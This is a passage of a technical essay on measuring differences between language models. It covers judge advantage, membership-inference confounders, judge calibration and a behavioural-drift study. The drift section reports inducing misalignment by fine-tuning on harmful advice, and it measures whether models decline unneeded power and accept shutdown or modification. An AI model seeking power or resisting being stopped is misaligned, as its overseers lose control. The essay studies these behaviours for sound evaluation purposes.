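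An example shows why the sample has to be so large. Suppose an answer has 20 words and each word has ten plausible choices, which makes 10²⁰ possible answers. In one case, two models choose at random from the same half of these answers. In another, each model chooses from a different half, so the total variation distance is 1. In either case, an evaluator who collects 10,000 answers from each model will almost certainly never see the same answer twice, and so cannot tell the cases apart without knowing the rule that separates the halves. A judge who knows the rule, perhaps that one model always uses an even number of letters, would identify the model correctly every time in the second case.

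Valiant and Valiant's result describes the worst case, and real models are not arbitrary distributions. Fewer samples may be enough if the evaluator has the models' probabilities or can defend assumptions about how the models differ. With only output text and no such assumptions, the strongest claim an evaluator can realistically make is limited to a named list of judges.

### Lower bounds and privacy auditing

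Showing that two sources differ is much easier, because one successful judge is enough. It doesn't require knowing the capacity of a judge class or the number of possible outputs.

Privacy auditors report their results as lower bounds of this kind. Differential privacy, in its simplest form, guarantees that including one person's record in the training data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If this guarantee is proved for ε = 0.1, no attack can have an advantage above 0.025 in guessing whether the record was included, regardless of its method or computing power. An audit runs an actual attack and uses its success to bound the true ε from below.

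Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it. The attack classifies the record as "included" for 300 models in the first group and 100 in the second. Clopper–Pearson limits show with 95 percent confidence that the first rate is at least 0.272 and the second is at most 0.120. Their ratio is therefore at least 2.26, and ε is at least ln 2.26, or about 0.8. The audit would refute a developer's claim that ε is 0.5. If the attack had done no better than chance, the auditor would report a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with both perfect privacy and a leak that the attack missed.

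Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea audited the private training of neural networks in this way in 2020. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used an audit to show that a published implementation was less private than claimed.

Hasan's pairwise result also gives a lower bound. If the judge saw 1,000 independent pairs, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit for the whole-sample advantage after fine-tuning is 0.043 − 0.019 = 0.024. With 500 pairs, it is 0.016. The same limit applies to the advantage of the best pairwise judge on prompts of this kind. It also applies to the total variation distance between the two models' answers, averaged over the prompts, because a pairwise advantage can never exceed that distance.

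## When a small advantage matters: repeated queries and rare differences

A distinguishing advantage cannot be dismissed as negligible on its size alone. It describes a single verdict, but anyone trying to identify the model behind a service can usually ask more than one question. An advantage of 0.01 hardly matters for one answer, yet it can be enough to identify the model after several thousand. A small average advantage can also come from a few outputs that completely reveal the source.

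### How verdicts add up

In the guessing game, the experimenter tosses a coin every round to choose the source. Suppose instead that one toss chooses the source for a whole session, and the judge gives a separate verdict on each output. If the verdicts are independent and each is right with probability 0.581, the majority verdict is right much more often than any single verdict.

| Verdicts | Majority is right |
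|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 11 | 71% |
| 51 | 88% |
| 101 | 95% |
| 201 | 99% |

With N verdicts and a single-verdict advantage of A, the number of right verdicts exceeds half by NA on average, and its standard deviation is about √N/2. The excess grows with N but the random variation grows only with √N. The majority is therefore right with a probability of about Φ(2A√N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 95 percent, 2A√N has to be 1.645, so

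N ≈ 0.68/A².

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of outputs needed. An advantage of 0.081 takes about 100 outputs, 0.01 takes about 6,800, and 0.001 takes about 680,000.

Showing that a judge has an advantage takes more data than using that advantage to identify a source. An evaluator needs about 1.96/A² verdicts for 80 percent power, nearly three times as many as someone who already knows the judge's accuracy needs to identify the source about 95 percent of the time. If the advantage is 0.08, the evaluator has to distinguish an accuracy of 58 percent from 50, whereas identifying the source only requires telling whether the judge answers "A" 58 percent of the time or 42. An evaluation with 100 verdicts will therefore usually miss this advantage, even though 100 outputs are enough to identify the source about 95 percent of the time with the same judge.

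A majority vote works only if the judge answers "A" more than half the time for A and less than half the time for B. GPT-5.4 accepted 18 percent of its own copies and 5 percent of Gemini's imitations, so a majority vote would almost always be "imitator". Someone who knows these rates can use a lower cutoff, such as calling the partner a copy if GPT-5.4 accepts it in more than 11 percent of games.

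### When the rule fails

Correlated errors limit how much repeated queries can improve accuracy. If the verdicts in a session have an intraclass correlation of 0.05, then however many there are, they are equivalent to at most 1/0.05 = 20 independent verdicts. With an advantage of 0.081, the accuracy of the majority verdict would level off at about 77 percent.

If the judge relies on the same cue each time, extra verdicts may add nothing. A judge might recognize the teacher by its numbered lists, and the student might use more of them in answers about code. In a session of coding questions, most of the verdicts would then be wrong for the same reason. Asking the judge 101 times about one response is no better, and at low temperature a model tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. Accumulating evidence therefore requires varied prompts.

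Rare but decisive evidence accumulates much faster than the rule predicts. Suppose 2 percent of A's outputs contain a phrase that B never uses. The phrase gives a judge of single outputs an advantage of 0.01, so by the rule, the judge would need about 6,800 outputs. But a judge that answers "A" if the phrase appears at least once in the session, and "B" otherwise, is right 95 percent of the time after 114 outputs. The number of outputs needed grows with the inverse of the advantage instead of its inverse square.

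Lee, in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2024), gives a formula that covers both cases. It uses the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q,

H² = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

When H² is at most 1/2, the best rule needs between about 0.6/H² and 2.3/H² independent observations to tell P from Q with 95 percent accuracy. For verdicts that are correct with probability 1/2 + A under either source, H² is about 2A². For the telltale phrase, H² is about A.

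### Bit security

Cryptographers account for repeated attacks when they measure a scheme's strength. A scheme has λ bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^λ units of work. The conventional formula is log₂(T/ε), where T is the work required by the most efficient attack and ε is its advantage. This works for problems such as finding a key, where the attacker can check each result. An attack that succeeds one time in 1,000 will probably succeed within a few thousand tries. In a guessing game, the attacker cannot check individual guesses and has to accumulate evidence, which takes work proportional to 1/ε².

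The conventional formula therefore underrates some schemes. Lee gives the example of pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that should look random. For a seed of λ bits, a quick test can have an advantage of about 2^(−λ/2). With a 128-bit seed, the formula gives not much more than 64 bits of security, although an attacker would need about 2^128 observations to exploit the advantage. Using log₂(T/ε²) instead gives about 128 bits. By the same formula, an advantage of 0.081 corresponds to about 7 bits if each verdict takes one unit of work, and 128 bits would require an advantage of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

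Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed a definition in 2018 that produces the square without a special rule for guessing games. As Lee presents it, the adversary may decline to answer, and its advantage is the share of the information in the secret that its answers reveal. Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss, and the adversary answers in a share c of rounds and is right in a share β of those, whichever way the coin fell. Its advantage is then

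c × (1 − h(β)), where h(β) = −β log₂ β − (1 − β) log₂(1 − β).

For an adversary that always answers, this is about 2.9A² when A is small. A judge that has a 58.1 percent chance of being right on each item scores 0.019. A judge that recognizes 16.2 percent of items with certainty and declines the rest scores 0.162, more than eight times as much. If it had to guess on the other items, its accuracy would also be 58.1 percent.

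Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, proved that the best adversaries under this definition are deterministic and follow a simple threshold rule. Lee objects that the definition has no clear practical meaning and gives no reason for how it counts declining to answer. His alternative measures the resources needed to show an observer, who sees only wins and losses, that the adversary does better than guessing. An evaluator running a significance test is in the same position as this observer. But wins and losses on single outputs cannot separate the two judges in the example, so Micciancio and Walter's measure is more useful for finding out whether a few outputs reveal the source.

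Hasan's swap-consistency filter also lets the judge decline to give a verdict. Suppose one of two anonymous services runs the teacher and the other runs the fine-tuned student, and a user sends both the same prompts. With one verdict per pair and the whole-sample advantage of 0.043, the user needs about 370 pairs to identify the teacher with 95 percent accuracy. If the user judges every pair in both orders and ignores conflicting verdicts, about 190 pairs are enough. The number of judge calls is nearly the same, but the user needs about half as many responses from the services.

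### Identifying a model from forty words

*Forty Questions* (October 2026), which identifies models from one-word answers, shows how quickly weak evidence can accumulate. For each of its 94 known models, it sums the log probabilities of the observed answers under that model, then picks the model with the highest total.

| Questions, one answer each | Exact model identified |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
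| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

These rates were measured on answers left out of the profiles, so they do not depend on an assumption of independence.

Unusual answers contribute much of the evidence. Most models might answer "lavender" when asked for a smell, but a model that answers "petrichor" tends to give that answer again. A simpler method that counted only matches with each model's most common answers identified 76 percent of models from 40 answers, while the full method identified 92 percent on the same questions.

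Asking new questions helped more than repeating old ones, especially in small samples. Asking twenty questions once identified 78.2 percent of models, while asking ten questions twice identified 68.0 percent. A change that affects all the answers together is harder to overcome. In a test of 14 models with 31 questions asked twice, telling the model it was "Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered accuracy from 98 to 86 percent. Doubling the number of answers raised accuracy to 91 percent.

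The method is cheap enough for routine audits. For $7.20, the study checked 96 services offering 13 open models, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4 31B instead. Two of its three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4, and its token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The provider maintained that it was serving Maverick. The method can only choose among models that have been profiled, so it assigns an unknown model to its nearest relative among them.

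### Imitation games with one to eight turns

A judge that chooses its own questions can accumulate evidence within a conversation. Mitropolsky and colleagues limited some of their imitation games to between one and eight turns. Claude Opus 4.6 caught Gemini's imitation in 40 percent of games with one turn and 90 percent with three or more. Gemini caught Claude's imitation in 20 percent of games with one turn and 70 to 80 percent with three to five. Repetition helps only if the judge has some advantage to begin with, and Ministral, a weak judge, accepted Gemini's imitation nearly every time, however many turns it had.

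The number of games for each turn limit is not stated. If it was ten, as the round percentages suggest, the 95 percent intervals for Claude's two rates are 17 to 69 percent and 60 to 98 percent, and the difference has a p-value of 0.06. The similar rise for Gemini makes a real effect more likely, but these data are not enough to tell whether the effect follows the inverse-square rule. The rates also cover only imitators, and calculating an advantage requires the rate at which the judge accepted its own copies under the same limits.

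Imitators can also learn from repeated queries. In other games, the imitator could question a copy of its target beforehand. Gemini imitated Claude successfully every time after a single query. Claude imitated Gemini best after five queries and did worse with fewer or more, but the samples were small, so this pattern could easily be chance.

### One accuracy, several kinds of difference

An accuracy of 58.1 percent can mean that the judge has a 58.1 percent chance of being right on every item, or that 16.2 percent of items reveal the source and the judge guesses on the rest (0.162 + 0.838/2 = 0.581). With one verdict per item, the sequence of right and wrong answers has the same distribution in both cases, so testing more items cannot distinguish them.

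The judge's scores can distinguish these cases, because each case produces a different ROC curve. The curve plots the true positive rate, which is the fraction of A's outputs that the judge attributes to A, against the false positive rate, which is the fraction of B's outputs that it wrongly attributes to A. The next table compares three possible differences between models. In all three, the best judge of single outputs has an accuracy of 0.581.

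| How the difference is spread | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives | True positives at 0.1% false positives | Outputs needed for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output is equally weak evidence | 0.581 | 1.4% | 0.14% | 101 |
| Scores follow two overlapping bell curves | 0.614 | 2.8% | 0.37% | 65 |
| 16.2% of each model's outputs are unmistakable | 0.649 | 17.2% | 16.3% | 13 |

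Suppose the judge sees 1,000 outputs from each model and uses a cutoff that wrongly attributes ten of B's outputs to A. If the evidence is spread evenly across A's outputs, the judge correctly attributes only about 14 of them, so about 58 percent of its attributions to A are right. If the evidence is concentrated in some of A's outputs, the judge correctly attributes 172, and about 95 percent of its attributions to A are right.

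The AUC also differs between the three cases, but it is a less direct measure. Hasan's DistilBERT classifier had an AUC of 0.658 for the fine-tuned Qwen student. At the same accuracy, bell curves would give 0.637 and complete concentration would give 0.677. The AUC may be higher than 0.637 because some responses were much easier to recognize than others, but a badly placed cutoff could also explain the difference. The full ROC curve would show which explanation is right.

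### Signs of concentration in the Hasan study

Judging each pair twice, once in each order, also helps distinguish a few large differences from a small advantage on every pair. If a few pairs are unmistakable, the judge will be right about them in both orders, so its verdicts will be more consistent than if the same average advantage were spread evenly over all pairs. Assuming that the judge has no position bias and that its two verdicts on a pair are otherwise independent, the expected counts for 1,000 pairs are as follows.

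| Student and type of difference | Right in both orders | Conflicting verdicts | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, from published figures | 424 | 356 | 220 |
| Before, evenly spread | 362 | 479 | 158 |
| Before, concentrated | 403 | 398 | 199 |
| After fine-tuning, from published figures | 310 | 466 | 224 |
| After, evenly spread | 295 | 496 | 209 |
| After, concentrated | 315 | 457 | 228 |

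Before fine-tuning, the verdicts were far too consistent for the difference to be spread evenly across pairs. The concentrated model, in which some pairs are unmistakable and the rest indistinguishable, fits better, though not perfectly. After fine-tuning, it fits well, with about 8.6 percent of pairs unmistakable. But an evenly spread difference is still possible, with a p-value of about 0.06 for 1,000 pairs and higher for 500.

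Even the pattern before fine-tuning does not prove that some responses were unmistakable. A judge that always picks the longer response would also be consistent, but it would often be wrong. Hasan's judge was wrong in both orders on 220 pairs, so its consistency must come partly from chance or from biases unrelated to authorship. Reading the pairs it got right in both orders would help show whether they contain clear signs of authorship.

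Results by category can show that a difference is concentrated in certain responses if those responses share a category that the evaluator defined. Hasan found larger advantages in some categories, which would fit a concentrated difference, but the samples are too small to confirm this, especially after correcting for testing many categories. A breakdown by category would not reveal a giveaway that appears equally often in every category.

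### Membership inference and rare successes

Research on membership inference, where the judge guesses whether a record was in a model's training data, faces the same problem. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues compared two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05 percent of the time about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05 percent, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

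Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure. Their attack, LiRA, trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles more. At low false positive rates, it was about ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

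In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues applied LiRA to language models with up to a billion parameters. It did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Many decisions about individual records also changed so much between training runs that they were indistinguishable from coin tosses. A confident identification in one run may therefore be weak evidence that the same record would be exposed in another. Attacks on language models also need a fair test set, because otherwise a judge may only be detecting that the records outside the training data are newer.

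Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of data. If a judge attributes none of 1,000 outputs from B to A, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit for its false positive rate is about 0.3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 outputs with no errors. The evaluator also has to choose the cutoff on separate data, because a cutoff placed just above the highest score in the test set would guarantee no false positives in that set.

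Average accuracy is an especially poor way to detect rare differences. If one in 1,000 of A's outputs contains something that B never produces, the judge's resulting advantage is 0.0005, and detecting it from accuracy with 80 percent power takes about 7.8 million verdicts. An evaluator who knows what to look for can search for it directly with far fewer outputs, because a sample of 3,000 from A has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one example.

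### Setting a margin for repeated queries

The equivalence margin has to depend on how many outputs someone can collect from the same source. Hasan's definition of indistinguishability allows for this by limiting the judge to q queries, but the pairwise test measures how well the judge does with a single pair.

Suppose a developer wants to ensure that a judge who sees 1,000 outputs identifies the source no more than 60 percent of the time. If the evidence is spread evenly and the verdicts are independent, the single-output advantage must be at most 0.004. An equivalence test with that margin and 80 percent power requires about 134,000 verdicts, even if the true advantage is zero.

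This margin does not protect against a difference concentrated in a few outputs. An advantage of 0.004 can mean that 0.8 percent of outputs are unmistakable, in which case 1,000 outputs almost always reveal the source. The only general guarantee is that the best advantage with N outputs is at most N times the best advantage with one. To use this guarantee here, the developer would have to show that no judge has a single-output advantage above 0.0001. Testing even one judge against that margin would take about 214 million verdicts.

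It is more practical to treat a session of 1,000 outputs as one observation and ask the judge for a single verdict on all of it. With a margin of 0.10, the equivalence test then needs about 214 independent sessions, or 214,000 outputs. This is more than the 134,000 in the earlier calculation, but the test requires no assumption about how the difference is spread or whether verdicts within a session are independent. The result still applies only to the judges the developer tests, and those judges must be able to combine evidence from the whole session.

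## From judge accuracy to a claim about behaviour

Evaluators usually report an advantage because they want to make a claim about behavior, for example that a student model has kept its teacher's caution, or that an update has made a model less safe. Getting from a judge's accuracy to such a claim takes four steps:

1. The judge identifies the source more often than chance.
2. So the two models' outputs differ.
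3. They differ in the behavior of interest.
4. The difference is large enough to matter.

Confidence intervals and significance tests support only the claim that the judge beats chance. The outputs may look different because of how the evaluator collected them, or the models may really differ but only in punctuation.

A judge's advantage is a poor measure of how much two models' behaviour differs. If one model ends every answer with a blank line and the other never does, a judge can reach the maximum advantage of 1/2, even if users would never notice a difference. Conversely, fine-tuning could more than double the share of harmful answers, from 0.4 to 0.9 percent, and a judge that can use only those answers to tell the models apart would have an advantage of just 0.0025. Kaplan calculates that detecting this advantage with 80 percent power requires about 314,000 verdicts, while comparing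 the two rates directly requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

If a behavior is visible in single outputs, the difference in its rate between student and teacher cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is twice the best possible advantage. But an evaluator knows only the advantages of the judges that took part, so low measured advantages do not rule out a large difference in the rate. An advantage also has no direction, so a value of 0.081 is compatible with a student that refuses either more or fewer requests than its teacher.

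### Differences that come from the data collection

Research on membership inference has produced clear cases of judges that beat chance for the wrong reason. Membership inference attacks try to identify a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to a passage's words. A fair test needs two sets of passages that differ only in whether the model trained on them. Developers often keep their training data secret, so many researchers compared older text, which the model had probably trained on, with text from after its cutoff date.

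*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) warned that when the non-member passages come from after the training cutoff, a threshold chosen on the data tests for a passage's date instead of its membership. An average of 39.3 percent of seven-word sequences in ordinary held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, compared with 13.9 percent in articles from after the cutoff.

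Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then built "blind" classifiers that never query the model. On each of the eight datasets they examined, a blind classifier did better than the best published attack. The next table shows four of these datasets.

| Dataset | False positive rate | True positives, best attack | True positives, blind classifier |
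|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events before 2017 and from 2023 onward) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers from February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, just checking whether a passage mentioned a date in 2023 or later beat the best attack. The research papers were only a month apart, and the blind classifier's lead there is too small to mean much. But the vocabulary changed even in that month, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

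Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, used a classifier that only counts words. Researchers had already matched the publication years of the two sets of Gutenberg books, but the classifier's AUC was still 0.997 because the website had changed the standard text it adds to each book. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC fell to 0.889. On random splits of the Pile, a public training dataset, it was between 0.48 and 0.55, as it should be when the two sets have the same source.

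Cleaning up the data afterwards can introduce a new difference between the training and held-out passages. In the random splits, many held-out passages overlapped with the training data, so another group removed them. Under the strictest overlap rule, the word-counting classifier's AUC rose to 0.86 on computer code, probably because the remaining held-out passages were unusual. Under a milder rule, the classifier stayed near chance on every subset except code, and on those subsets the published attacks did not do significantly better than guessing.

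Whether a dataset passes such a check can depend on the measure. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences in most of the newer benchmarks it examined but considered LAION-MI mostly unaffected, although Das and colleagues had beaten the best attack on it with a blind classifier. Both findings can be right, because *FiMMIA* describes its check in terms of the AUC, which is an average, and LAION-MI's items were selected to be hard to separate on average. The blind classifier exploited a small number of unusual captions that it could classify with confidence.

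Newer benchmarks avoid the problem. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a copy of a model saved partway through training and compares passages it has already been trained on with passages due later in the same run. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks while controlling for such confounders, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. In a version with deliberately mismatched text sets, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attack's 0.18 margin over chance.

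A comparison of two models has the same weakness if one model's outputs come from last year's logs and the other's from this year's. A judge could then tell the outputs apart by noticing which events the users asked about.

### Telling Claude Opus to ignore style

A judge may tell models apart by differences in their own writing that have nothing to do with the behavior of interest. Mitropolsky and colleagues tested this in their imitation games, where a model has to tell its own copies from imitators. They told the judge not to ask about identity, provider or training, and not to rely on formatting, verbosity, tone or punctuation. They also told it to set at least one substantive task, for example in math or coding. Another version of the instructions required the tasks to be difficult and have answers the judge could verify. The imitators' instructions stayed the same throughout.

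| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Usual instructions | Ignore style and identity | Ignore both, set hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 40 | 1 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Caught Qwen3 32B | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Caught Ministral 8B | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Recognized its own copy | 39 of 40 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Opus's advantage over Gemini fell from 0.26 to 0.02, and its advantage over Qwen from 0.47 to 0.14, although none of the models had changed. Sampling error cannot explain the drop for Gemini, since the 95 percent interval for the fall in the catch rate runs from 29 to 66 percentage points. When Mitropolsky and colleagues reworded the instructions without forbidding anything, Opus caught Gemini in 11 of 20 games, the same rate as before, so the drop was not an effect of changing the instructions as such.

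The advantage of 0.26 therefore came mainly from style and from answers to questions about identity, so it is not good evidence that Gemini reasons less well than Opus. On the hard tasks, the advantage for Qwen rose back up to 0.30, so part of that difference probably reflects ability. The advantage for Gemini rose to 0.10, but this rise could be due to chance.

The ban on style made a statistically clear difference in only two of the 12 combinations of judge and partner, both with Opus as the judge. When Gemini was the judge, the ban had little clear effect, but adding a request for hard tasks lowered Gemini's success against Qwen from 25 of 25 games to 15. Results under such instructions depend on the judge's skill at choosing tasks as well as on the difference between the models. Mitropolsky and colleagues conclude that surface cues matter for some pairs of models but do not explain the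 overall pattern.

Telling judges to ignore style is also an imperfect control. The transcripts show that the judges asked more substantive questions, but tone or formatting may still have influenced their verdicts. Editing out stylistic differences before the judges see the text is more reliable.

### Controls for prompts, length and formatting

A prompt-only judge is given the prompts without the responses. If it beats chance, the two models answered different kinds of prompts, and any other judge's advantage may come from that difference. When both models answer every prompt, as in Hasan's study, a prompt-only judge scores exactly one half and the check is unnecessary. The check is useful if the evaluator drops some responses. For example, if one model often runs out of space on long prompts and the evaluator discards its unfinished answers, its remaining prompts will be shorter on average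 than the other model's.

A small difference in answer length could alone produce Hasan's pairwise result. Suppose the two models' answer lengths are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the teacher's mean is 0.29 standard deviations higher. A judge that always picks the longer answer as the teacher's then has a pairwise advantage of 0.081. If the standard deviation is 100 words, the teacher's answers are only 29 words longer on average.

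To remove this cue, the evaluator can compare only answers of nearly equal length, or shorten both to the same number of sentences. Shortening them to the same number of words may not be enough, because a shortened answer may stop mid-sentence, while one that was already complete ends with a full stop. A limit on output length creates a similar cue if one model reaches it more often and is cut off mid-sentence.

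Normalizing the formatting means removing headings and bold type, turning bullet points into ordinary sentences, and making spaces and quotation marks uniform. The evaluator should then retrain any classifier on the normalized text, because a classifier that relied on bullet points may fail without them even if other differences remain. A language model can also rewrite both sets of answers in one plain style, but it may soften a rude answer or correct a wrong one, and so remove the behavior the evaluator wanted to study.

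Length matching carries the same risk. Suppose the teacher refuses 10 percent of requests and the student 20 percent, and refusals are always much shorter than other answers. Matching by length pairs refusals only with refusals, so both matched samples have the same refusal rate. An evaluator should therefore report the advantage with and without each control. If the advantage falls sharply after length matching, the judge may have relied on length itself or on a behaviour that affects length, and someone has to read the responses to find out which.

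### When a judge labels behavior

The direct way to test a claim about behaviour is to measure how often each model shows that behaviour. The judge labels each response, for example as harmful or harmless, instead of guessing which model wrote it. This avoids the problem of irrelevant cues, but the labels also contain errors.

Two rates describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. If the true rate of harmful responses is θ, the judge reports

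observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose two models both misbehave 10 percent of the time, and the judge catches 90 percent of the misbehavior in each. But one model writes more bluntly, and the judge flags 13 percent of its harmless responses as harmful, compared with 5 percent for the other model.

| | Misbehavior the judge catches | False alarms | Observed rate |
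|---|---|---|---|
| Polite model | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.135 |
| Blunt model | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 | 0.90 × 0.13 = 0.117 | 0.207 |

The true gap is zero, but the observed gap is 0.072, which is six standard errors from zero with 2,000 independent responses from each model. More responses would only make the false conclusion that a gap exists look more certain.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

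If people label a sample of the responses, the evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares several ways of doing this. The oldest is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

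The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. For the polite model, J is 0.85 and the corrected rate is (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10. For the blunt model, J is 0.77 and the corrected rate is (0.207 − 0.13)/0.77 = 0.10. The corrected rates are equal, so the gap between the uncorrected rates came from the judge's errors.

The false gap disappears only because the formula uses each model's own error rates. To save on human labels, an evaluator might measure the judge's errors on the polite model and use them for both. The blunt model's corrected rate would then be (0.207 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.185, and the false gap would grow from 0.072 to 0.085. With shared calibration, the specificity term in the numerator cancels out of the difference, so the correction divides the observed gap by J, which enlarges the gap whether it is real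 or false.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead. In the version that Fiedler recommends, called PPI++, the estimate is

θ = human rate on the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all other responses − judge's rate on the labeled sample).

The term in parentheses uses the larger set of responses to correct for chance differences in the labeled sample. Suppose people find misbehavior in 22 of 200 responses from the blunt model, or 11 percent. The judge flags 22 percent of the same 200 and 20.7 percent of another 2,000, so the labeled sample probably had slightly more misbehavior than average. The weight λ that minimizes the variance is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 0.110 − 0.4 × 0.013 = 0.105. The standard error is about 0.018, compared with 0.021 for the human labels alone. If the judge is bad, λ approaches zero and the method relies on the human labels,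 whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero.

Fiedler tested the methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key from which the models' true accuracies can be calculated. Each judge received a model's reasoning without its final answer and classified the reasoning as leading to the correct answer or not. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The next table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

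| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.048 | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

The shared calibration gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign. The estimate from the uncorrected labels already had the wrong sign, because the judge marked 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's. The correction multiplied the error by about 2.6. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal. PPI++ gave the right sign but overestimated the gap by a factor of three, and its interval missed the true value.

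Fiedler advises evaluators to estimate J separately for each model and report the difference with an interval. On biology questions, this would have revealed a clear problem with shared calibration, since J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. But on math questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and shared calibration still produced a significant gap of −0.089. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing the calibration when two models are close in accuracy.

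### An instrument for behavioral drift

Kaplan's October 2026 study shows how to measure a change in behavior with a stated precision. It defines drift as the change in the share of a model's answers that a classifier, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labels as aligned. Three sets of questions, one for each behavior, test whether a model declines power or resources that its task does not need, accepts being stopped or modified by its operator, and refuses harmful requests. The study tests Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot.

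The null comparison uses two samples of answers from the same model, so the true drift is zero. On the self-interest questions, the 95 percent interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 model configurations, which is the expected 5 percent. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point change in a study that ran each model once would be within normal sampling variation.

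To show that the instrument can detect real drift, Kaplan induced drift by fine-tuning models, each on 6,000 medical questions and answers, with a chosen share of the answers giving subtly harmful advice. Kaplan compared these models with one fine-tuned only on correct advice, because fine-tuning can change behavior whatever its content. With reasoning off, fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points.

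| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The values are changes on the self-interest questions, in percentage points. A test with reasoning on would have passed the model with 75 percent harmful training, although it was far less aligned with reasoning off. A null result therefore applies only to the configuration tested. Averaging can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, the overall score on seven kinds of behavior fell by an insignificant 2.6 points, while the self-interest score fell by about 18.

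The classifier gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time when it scored the same replies twice. In the noise accounting, 2 to 16 percent of each comparison's variability came from the classifier's inconsistency, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding questions would therefore help more than making the classifier more consistent. With 30 self-interest questions, the smallest drift detectable with 80 percent power is about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama.

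Where Kaplan finds no drift, the study reports the largest drift consistent with the data. For the model with 75 percent harmful training and reasoning on, the 90 percent interval is −2.9 to 0.9, so the drift is within 2.9 points of zero. For 25 percent harmful training with reasoning off, the corresponding bound is 9.2 points, which is too large to support a claim of no change. The 2.9-point bound is somewhat optimistic because the two models compared ran on different servers, and Kaplan found that the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

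### Do a judge's stable biases cancel?

Kaplan argues that the judge in a drift test need not be more capable than the model it judges, because its biases cancel in the comparison as long as they are the same before and after the change. As evidence, he points out that two samples from the same model show no difference, whatever errors the judge makes. He allows an exception for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots.

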